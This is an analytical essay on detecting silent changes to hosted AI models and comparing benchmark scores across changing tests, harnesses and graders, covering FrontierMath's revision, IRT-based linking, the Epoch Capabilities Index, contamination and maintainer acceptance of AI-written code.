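All of these methods compare a service with its own past, unless the tester has another reference. If a company has served a more coarsely rounded copy of a model since the first day, tracking its replies over time won't reveal the rounding, because the replies have been consistent throughout. Audits of model substitution test whether the service is running the model it advertises.

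For an open-weight model, the auditor can download the weights, run them on trusted hardware and use Model Equality Testing to compare the replies with those from the hosted model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares several such techniques. More directly, the auditor can give both copies the same random seed, or set the temperature to zero, and compare the outputs token by token. The auditor still has to allow for differences in chips and software, which can make the same weights produce slightly different text.

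Fingerprinting is less demanding. The auditor asks a set of specially written questions, and a program trained on the replies of known models picks the closest match. Designers make the test insensitive to small changes so that it still recognises a model after light fine-tuning. It can therefore reveal that a host has swapped one model family for another, but it is a poor way to detect rounding or a small update.

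Closed models are harder to audit because nobody outside the company has a trusted copy. The best substitute is a large set of replies that someone collected at launch. Without one, an auditor can still look for a switch to a known cheaper model. One Hacker News commenter suggested that MarginLab run Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model alongside Opus. If Anthropic were sometimes quietly replacing Opus with Sonnet, Opus's score would drop to Sonnet's level in those periods and then recover.

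A provider could also prove which model it ran. One cryptographic method lets it do so without revealing the weights, but each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. TOPLOC, which requires less computation, condenses some of the model's internal calculations into a short record that others can check. Both methods require the provider's cooperation, so they are most useful to a company that wants to prove its honesty.

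### What these methods miss

The more sensitive a detector is, the more harmless changes it reports. A provider that moves a model to new chips or updates its software can shift the probabilities without making the answers worse. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose even these changes, because they can prevent researchers from reproducing results. For a customer who only cares about quality, however, an alarm justifies further tests but not yet a complaint.

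Methods that examine one token can also miss important changes. The same researchers think this is rare because most realistic changes involve the model's parameters and should affect the first token, but the confirmed cases at Anthropic suggest otherwise. A tester who sent "x" to the API every hour would have noticed none of the three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026. MarginLab's approach could in principle have caught the lower reasoning effort and the limit on reply length, but not the bug in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

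Intermittent faults are also hard to detect from outside. Anthropic's misrouting fault of August 2025 at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A monitor sending one request an hour would have had an 18% chance of encountering it at least once in a day, and one odd reply in 24 would barely have moved the average. A coding agent is more exposed because it makes many requests for each task. If a task takes 50 requests and the fault affects requests at random, a third of tasks will encounter it, though the agent may recover.

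A provider can also defeat a test by recognising it. Few customers send the letter "x" once an hour, so a provider could store the old probabilities for that prompt and keep returning them. MarginLab sends the same 50 tasks every day, and a dishonest provider could run them on an untouched copy of the model. There is no evidence that any provider has done this, and getting caught would hurt a provider more than admitting a change. But a tester can make recognition harder by using ordinary-looking prompts, several accounts and irregular hours. Disguising the prompts need not weaken log-probability tracking, because prompts of about 30 tokens worked slightly better than a single letter.

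Providers can also make testing harder without intending to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive there. Two endpoints on Amazon's cloud service hid the model's reasoning, so the testers could not see the first token it produced.

Small, frequent checks and large graded tests work best together. A tester can check a model's probabilities or border inputs every hour, and run a large set of graded tasks only when the results shift. The date of the shift tells the tester which periods to compare, so there is no need to test for a decline every day and risk a false alarm each time. But the old version may be gone by the time the shift is detected. To find out whether the new one is worse, the tester must already have a few thousand graded runs of the old one, with the harness,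 settings and tasks on record.

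## Comparing scores when tests, settings and models change

If a model scored 60% on a benchmark last year and its successor scores 70% today, the difference is due to the models alone only if everything else about the test stayed the same, which is rare. Evaluators correct questions, update harnesses and raise limits, and providers withdraw old models. The two scores are still comparable if the evaluators recorded what they used each time and somebody has measured the effect of the changes.

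### What to record with a score

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* is a good example of a full record. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, and this version has 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private.

| What to record | Epoch AI's record for FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Dated name, such as o4-mini-2025-04-16 |
| Question set | Named and dated set of 48 private problems |
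| Prompt | Full text |
| Harness | Published code, and a version number for the benchmark |
| Tools | Python with eight libraries, each with its version number, and 30 seconds per call |
| Reasoning effort | Stated for each model, for example "high" |
| Limits | 1,000,000 tokens, with a forced answer after 660,000 |
| Grader | A program that runs the submitted answer for up to 30 seconds |
| Runs | Standard errors, and rules for questions that fail for technical reasons |

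Epoch AI describes the hardware only as typical for 2025. This lack of detail can matter for a coding agent, though it hardly matters for a mathematics problem.

### How much one change can move a score

Anthropic noticed the hardware problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. In this benchmark, an agent completes tasks by typing commands, and each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system tolerated short bursts. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment in which Anthropic ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six limits, from strict enforcement to no limit at all.

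Removing the limit raised the score by 6 points. Raising it to about three times the recommended resources cut crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so the agent must have been solving tasks that it could not solve before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tight limit therefore favours some models over others, and no fixed correction can remove that advantage.

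SWE-bench needs less memory, and providing five times as much raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on tests of this kind unless the configurations match.

Changing the harness can matter far more than that. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model has to work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort scored 54.8% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Going from medium to maximum effort raised the score from 38.6% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 98.4% to 98.6% with the other.

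Changing the harness can reverse a ranking. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. When CAIS ran both in the same plain harness, which offers only a command line, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. In Codex, OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.4 rose to 54.7%, and the smallest GPT-5.4 model rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. A common harness tests every model under the same conditions, but a customer who uses GPT-5.4 in Codex will get performance closer to OpenAI's figure.

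CAIS also had to hide each project's stored history and block GitHub, because agents could find the existing fixes in either place. It warns that agents may still be able to do this in the official copies. Two evaluators can therefore run the same 731 tasks but give the same model different opportunities to copy the fixes.

Tools also affect scores. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the only system with web search solved 14 problems that no other system solved. The systems also used different models and different numbers of runs, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of web search.

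A second run can give a different score even when the test, settings and model stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Runs with the same score can also differ in which problems they solve. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, which used different harnesses, but solved only four of the same problems in both.

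### The revision of FrontierMath Tier 4

Never changing a test is the simplest way to keep its scores comparable, but questions leak, errors stay in, and models reach the top of the scale, which Epoch AI says tends to happen within one to three years. Correcting or replacing questions fixes these problems, but the new scores are no longer on the same scale as the old ones.

Epoch AI at first made small repairs to Tier 4 and adjusted the old scores. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the full set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 2 are public.

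The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) reported a best score of 97.6% at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The first score comes from the old version of Tier 4 and the second from the corrected version, so the corrections could explain part of the rise.

That part is small. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the old Tier 4 at 40%, so a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 60%. The 2025 model scored 5%, which would have been roughly 8% on sound problems alone (5% divided by 0.6). This assumes that it failed every faulty problem and would have done as well on those problems as on the others if they had been sound.

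The 2025 model's score of 5% means it solved two or three of the 48 private problems. Even if it had also solved all 12 of the corrected problems, it would have solved at most 15 of the remaining 41, or 37%, which is about 60 points below Astra's score.

The revision matters much more for models released close together. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4. Astra's score appears 60 points higher, but 38% on the old version corresponds to about 63% on sound problems, so the real difference is closer to 34 points. In a plot of the published scores, nearly half of the sudden rise in the summer of 2026 would come from the correction of the test.

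The settings also changed. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it, and reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. Some of the July 2025 models might have scored higher with the larger limit. One of them, Grok 4, scored 2%, but 8 of its 48 attempts hit network errors or timeouts, which Epoch AI generally counted as wrong. These models' scores under the later settings can't be calculated from their earlier results.

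OpenAI's access to the problems probably does not explain Astra's result. OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems in the old version, and Epoch AI holds out the other 20. Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems that remain, so it missed at most one of the remaining held-out problems. Epoch AI had earlier found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of the others. Memorised solutions would produce the opposite pattern, though Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant.

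The revised Tier 4 has only one unsolved problem left, so it can measure little further improvement. A harder test can measure more, but it starts a new series of scores. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave each model the same harness and $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other systems scored 0%. The test leaves plenty of room for progress, but it cannot yet rank those four systems.

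### Tests that keep adding questions

Some benchmarks change on purpose. LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so an evaluator can restrict a test to problems published after the model's training data ends. Each score then applies to problems from a particular period. If one model scores 70% on the spring problems and its successor scores 65% on the autumn problems, the successor may be worse, the autumn contests may have been harder, or the first model may have seen some of the spring problems in training.

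An older model can help compare the two sets if its developer finished collecting the training data before the spring, because it cannot have memorised either one. If it scores 50% on the spring problems and 40% on the autumn ones, the autumn problems are harder, at least for that model, and the successor's 65% is probably the better result. The evaluator needs a common scale to say how much better.

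### How linking works

Linking usually starts from a formula that test designers developed for human exams. If a model has ability *C* and a test has difficulty *D*, the model's expected score is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

The slope *a* determines how quickly scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the difference between the two:

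$$C - D = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose the slope is 1 and a model scores 70% on an old test and 23% on a new one. Its ability is 0.85 above the old test's difficulty, since ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, and 1.21 below the new test's, since ln(0.23/0.77) = −1.21. If the model's ability is the same on both tests, the new test is harder by 0.85 + 1.21 = 2.06.

Contamination would produce the same scores. Suppose that the tests are equally hard and that the model deserves 23% on both, but memorised answers raised its result on the old test to 70%. If contamination adds an amount *k* to the model's apparent ability on the old test, then

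$$\text{gap} = (D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}}) + k$$

The difference between the two scores is 2.06, but it is the sum of two unknowns. Any pair of values that adds up to 2.06 fits equally well, and more runs of the same model will not help determine which pair is correct.

More models will, because the difference in difficulty is the same for all of them while contamination need not be. In this invented example, the developer of model C collected its training data before either test existed:

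| Model | Old test | New test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 23% | 2.06 |
| B | 60% | 27% | 1.40 |
| C | 45% | 17% | 1.38 |

Model C cannot be contaminated, so its gap of about 1.4 estimates the difference in difficulty between the old and new tests. Model B has nearly the same gap, so it is probably uncontaminated too. Model A's gap is larger by about 0.66. Without that excess, Model A would have scored about 55% on the old test, so contamination may have added 15 points to its score.

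This estimate is less certain than it looks. If each test had only 100 questions, the excess of 0.66 would be less than two standard errors, by the usual formula for independent questions. Model A could also be unusually good at the kind of question in the old test, which would produce the same excess as contamination. And the method depends on model C. If every available model had been trained on the old test to the same degree, all their gaps would be too large by the same amount, and the new test would look harder than it is.

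### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same formula to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models. Epoch AI ran 13 of the benchmarks itself, took scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and used developers' reported scores for the other 14, which are mostly older tests. Few models have scores on more than a fraction of the benchmarks, but a 2023 model and a 2026 model with no benchmark in common may still be comparable through other models that share benchmarks with each.

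Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, on tests with known errors, the highest achievable score counts as 100%. If a model has scores on both versions of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI uses only the score from the new version. It also takes each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings and hosts. This is meant to show what the model is capable of, but a model with more runs has more chances of a lucky score, just as a developer does by testing many variants on LMArena.

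Software then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores and chose the values that minimised the squared errors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which calculates a range of plausible values for each model.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to these two. An ECI of 160 means only that a model is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

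The same rise in score can be a larger advance on one benchmark than on another because their slopes differ. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13.

The main assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the original version explained 81% of the variation on average. But some errors were systematic. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic focuses on code.

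Such differences can change which model ranks first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses a different composite, which puts Astra 5 points behind Fable 5.1 overall. Both organisations may have calculated their scores correctly from the benchmarks they chose.

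### Contamination inside the index

Suppose that contamination raises every model's result on one benchmark by the same amount *k*, measured on the scale of the logarithm above. The formula becomes

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a(C-D)+k = a\left[C-\left(D-\frac{k}{a}\right)\right]$$

The fitting software cannot distinguish this from an easier test, so it lowers its estimate of the benchmark's difficulty by *k*/*a* and does not change its estimates of the models' abilities. Comparisons between models remain correct even if the same thing happens on every benchmark, but all the tests will seem easier than they are.

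Contamination is harmful when it increases from one generation of models to the next. If it affects most benchmarks, the software attributes the higher scores to greater ability. With a slope of 0.1 on every test, a *k* of 0.2 raises a score of 50% to 55% and adds 2 points to the model's ECI, as much as Astra's lead over Fable 5.1. The scores would not reveal the mistake because they would be consistent across benchmarks. Contamination on only a few benchmarks is easier to notice because the model scores higher on them than the index predicts, but real skill at those tasks has the same effect.

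Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates models whose developers have optimised for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the gap between open and closed models may be larger than the index shows. Epoch AI's own runs and the independent leaderboards do not protect against contamination, but they limit the effect of cherry-picked scores because their operators report good and bad results alike.

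The index also changes. It began with 38 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Overview* listed 41, and it later grew to 59. Whenever Epoch AI adds data and refits the statistical model behind the index, older AI models' values can shift slightly, even if nobody has retested them. Comparisons should therefore use values from the same edition of the index and note its date.

Limited overlap between tests also makes the scale harder for others to use. According to an explainer titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models have been run on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets are only weakly linked and Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Very new benchmarks are also hard to place on the scale while nearly every model scores close to zero. Researchers can tell that such a test is hard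 but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates its difficulty.

### When the old model or the old grader is gone

Linking works best when somebody can run old models on new tests. Providers of closed models eventually retire old snapshots, and after that nobody outside the company can run them. Researchers can keep running a model whose weights they have downloaded.

Stored answers can sometimes replace a rerun. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two problems in the old version of Tier 4. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the models' earlier answers and found that five model configurations had been right. The other was in the problem statement, so the earlier answers were to a different question and Epoch AI had to run the corrected problem. It did so only for models that had scored above 10%, and two of them solved it. Weaker models kept their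 old scores, though some might have solved it too. A rerun would have been impossible for any model that had already been retired.

Many benchmarks now use a language model as the grader, and that model can change too. The closest measurements come from economics, where *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI models find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The share of errors found rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months.

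If a benchmark's grader improved this much, the scores of unchanged models would fall steeply. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and the grader accepts all of these along with any wrong answer whose error it misses. The same answers would score 88% (60 + 0.7 × 40) with a grader that finds 30% of errors and 60.4% with one that finds 99%. Errors in a short benchmark answer are probably easier to find than errors in a research paper, so real graders may have improved less than this.

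Using a dated snapshot of the grading model keeps the grader from changing until the provider retires the snapshot. Before then, the evaluator can have the old and new graders mark the same stored answers and compare both with human experts' verdicts. If the graders disagree on 5% of the answers, the evaluator knows how far the change could move the scores, and the experts' verdicts show which grader was right.

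### Keeping a series going

Every change to a test needs a version number, and a published score should include it. Epoch AI did this with Tier 4, but readers can't tell from its version numbers which changes affect scores. It used 1.1.2 and 1.1.3 for routine software upgrades, then 1.1.4 for the repair of the two faulty problems, even though that repair changed several models' scores. If the version number rose by a larger step for any change that can affect scores, readers would know not to compare scores from before and after it.

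When a new version of a test replaces an old one, the evaluator should run several models on both. Models with mid-range scores are the most useful, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about difficulty. GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38% on the old Tier 4, would be a good choice. Small tests require several such models because the chance error for a single model is large. At a score of 50%, the error in one model's gap between two sets of about 45 problems is roughly 0.4 on the scale used above, about the difference between scores of 50% and 60%. Using the same problems in both versions reduces this error.

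Evaluators can use a few open-weight models as permanent reference points. Rerunning them after every harness update separates the effect of the update from any progress in new models. Evaluators can also check a new set-up against someone else's result, as CAIS did when it ran GPT-5.4 in Codex.

Evaluators should keep the full transcript of each attempt, including the model's tool calls and whatever reasoning the provider discloses, because they can't tell from the final answer alone whether a model ran out of tokens or copied a solution. Publishing transcripts lets outsiders check the grading but may leak the questions. Epoch AI publishes many of its logs behind a check that blocks web crawlers, and for FrontierMath it publishes only the attempts at public problems.

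Companies that build products on a model need to know whether the next version will still do their work. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that they set requirements for each kind of risk and block an upgrade that fails any of them. For a coding assistant, the new version might have to pass 95% of the database tests, format every reply correctly and produce no security faults. Separate requirements prevent an improvement in one area from hiding a failure in another. In the paper's small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, authentication and database code stayed stable from version to version, but structured data output often broke.

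The trial does not show how many tests a company needs. Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt three to five times, and they suspect a silent change because one database function passed all its tests one day and failed one the next day. With so few runs, randomness is just as likely an explanation. Five correct replies in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%, and a company that wants 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1% needs about 300 runs without a failure. Requiring a perfect score can also block good upgrades, because a version that formats 99% of its replies correctly has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

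A company can do all this only if it chooses when to upgrade. If it uses a dated snapshot, it can test the successor while the old version still runs, and it has until the retirement date to fix what breaks. The provider may have switched the model before testing begins if the company uses an alias instead.

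## How far scores track general performance

Contamination, selective reporting, faulty tests and silent changes can all distort a benchmark score, but a distorted score can still be informative. Suppose a model scores 60% on a coding benchmark, a rival scores 50%, and the model's predecessor scored 40% a year earlier. A reader may draw conclusions about level (the model can do about 60% of real programming tasks), ranking (it programs better than its rival) or trend (it has improved on its predecessor as much as the scores suggest).

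Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. If a lenient grader adds 20 points to every score, the level is wrong but the ranking and the trend are right. If each generation of models has seen more of the test than the last, the trend is too steep, even if every new model is better than the one before.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which suggests that benchmarks measure more than skill at their own questions. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

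Researchers summarise such agreement by extracting a common factor from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They first rescale each column to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Software then looks for the weights $w_j$ that make a weighted sum of the rescaled scores $z_{ij}$ differ as much as possible from model to model:

$$F_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

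The result, called the first principal component, is the single number that best summarises model *i*'s scores. If all *T* benchmarks have the same correlation *r* with one another, the share of the total variation that it captures is

$$\frac{1+(T-1)r}{T}$$

The first component would capture 8% of the variation in scores on 12 unrelated benchmarks, and 81% if every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had run on 96 model configurations, and the first component captured 79.4% of the variation.

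Scores on different tests also tended to rise and fall together among earlier models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 open base models on tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first principal component of these scores captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The researchers could also predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the results of much weaker models.

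Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a later analysis of newer benchmarks, including tests of agents and vision. The first component captured about half of the variation in scores. The exact share is uncertain because many models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, was high for models that did well on agent tasks but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on this component were all versions of Claude.

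One explanation for the agreement is that a single underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, including those outside any benchmark. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" possibility. Under the "contingent" possibility, abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores, but in the contingent case a new model may be no better than its predecessor at a task its developer had no reason to work on. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

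Benchmark scores could also agree because of gaming, since a developer who trains on material resembling every popular benchmark raises all the scores together. Artificial Analysis runs every test itself with a single harness, so selective reporting cannot explain the agreement in Zhu's data. Contamination could explain part of it.

A third explanation is general growth in scale, because newer models usually have more computing power and better data behind them. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates correlations. METR's time-horizon test, for example, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. If release date explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in each of two benchmarks, the correlation that remains among models of the same age is

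$$r_{\text{same age}} = \frac{r-R^2}{1-R^2}$$

Zhu found that release date explains about half of the variation in the common factor. If the same holds for each benchmark, the correlation of 0.79 falls to (0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.58 among contemporaries. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the chance that the better of two models on one benchmark is also the better one on another is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

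The figure is 79% for two models of any age but only 70% for two of the same age, so the lower figure is the relevant one for a customer choosing between this month's releases.

Zhu also removed the effect of release date from every score and repeated the analysis. The common factor then accounted for 59.6% of the variation shared across benchmarks, down from 74.5%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the true effect could be large or nil. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are often better.

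*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors rather than one dominant one, and only one of the eight correlated noticeably with model size. High scores on the others mostly reflected training data that suited the skill, as the contingent view predicts. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends as much on the researchers' rule for deciding which to keep as on the data.

In a more practical check, Zhu tested whether old scores can predict a new one by leaving out, one at a time, four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. Release date and scale explained 46% of the variation between models on the omitted benchmark, while the average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%. Scores therefore carry a good deal of information beyond a model's age. But each omitted benchmark was also public, so developers may have prepared for it too.

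### Tests that developers could not prepare for

Results on new or private questions help separate ability from preparation. On the fresh GSM1k problems, scores fell by about 8% for the worst models but hardly changed for the leading ones. On SWE-Bench Pro's private tasks, GPT-5's score fell further than Claude Opus 4.1's, which moved Opus 4.1 from just behind GPT-5 to just ahead. The gap between the two models could easily be chance on both the public and private sets, so the swap is weak evidence against the public ranking.

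Cognition has never published the tasks in its FrontierCode benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports each model's results at its best reasoning effort, after five runs at every effort level. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that the project's maintainers consider essential. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, GPT-5.5 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. These scores are far below the 80% to 95% that leading models reached on SWE-bench Verified a few months later, but FrontierCode's stricter grading and harder tasks probably explain much more of the difference than memorisation does.

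Opus 4.8 has a clear lead on FrontierCode, but GPT-5.5 had just moved ahead on the Artificial Analysis coding index when the index switched to DeepSWE. Memorised fixes are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because people wrote the tasks specially for both benchmarks. FrontierCode also grades style, scope and the tests that the model writes, and GPT-5.5 may be weaker at those. Even without gaming, two coding benchmarks can rank the same models differently because they measure different things.

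Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, so the best-known new tests may exaggerate models' weaknesses. Developers can also target a private test without seeing its tasks. Cognition has opened its evaluation to all model developers, who can use the results to tune later models.

Open mathematical problems are the strictest held-out test, because no answer exists to leak. OpenAI says one of its models "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics", according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This supports the view that the steep rise in mathematics scores in 2026 reflects real improvement, but not that a score shows a model's absolute level of mathematical ability. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem on FrontierMath Tier 4 but only 3% of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

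### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In March 2026 METR published a study of how coding scores translate into useful work. It recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes, without being told which were which.

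The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. Some of that difference is a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated the average human change as 90% of the way to acceptable. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the automatic grader's scores averaged 24 points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. At the average gap, a model that scores 60% on the benchmark would have an adjusted acceptance rate of about 36%, and maintainers would actually merge about 24% of its changes.

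Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were poorly written. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models. A ranking by test results alone therefore overstates GPT-5's value to a customer who has to maintain the code.

The evidence on the trend is much weaker. Both measures rose from model to model, but the difference between their rates of increase depends on which data METR includes.

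| Data | How much more slowly acceptance rose than test scores (points per year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for the human baseline | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that led the field when released | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx tasks only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn tasks only | −12.1 | 10.0 |

A real difference could arise even if scores tracked usefulness as closely as before. If maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass the tests, a 20-point rise in the score produces only a 10-point rise in the acceptance rate, although both grow by the same proportion.

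METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise the code after a reviewer's comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. On the other hand, the maintainers did not penalise the models for failing to write tests. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to models from late 2026.

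More recent evidence comes from comparing models' time horizons on benchmarks with their time horizons in AI companies' own work. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal research work and 41 times as long as the one Google reported for its internal work.

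Naam argues against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and the comparison has weaknesses. The benchmark horizons are estimates converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a company's staff may define a task or a success differently from METR. Errors in the human times could explain only a small part of the gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Real work also has vaguer goals than a benchmark task and no automatic grader, which probably accounts for much of the rest of the gap.

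### Pretraining loss as a measure

Developers have another measure of progress that involves no tasks at all. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, on a text of *N* tokens that it has not seen is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. The measure needs no answer key, harness or grader, and practice with multiple-choice formats does nothing for it.

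In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses in November and proposed that developers use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news, the losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began the run of mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms per token, the models' typical probability for the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

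*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyses the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. It fits two straight lines to the losses, which fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

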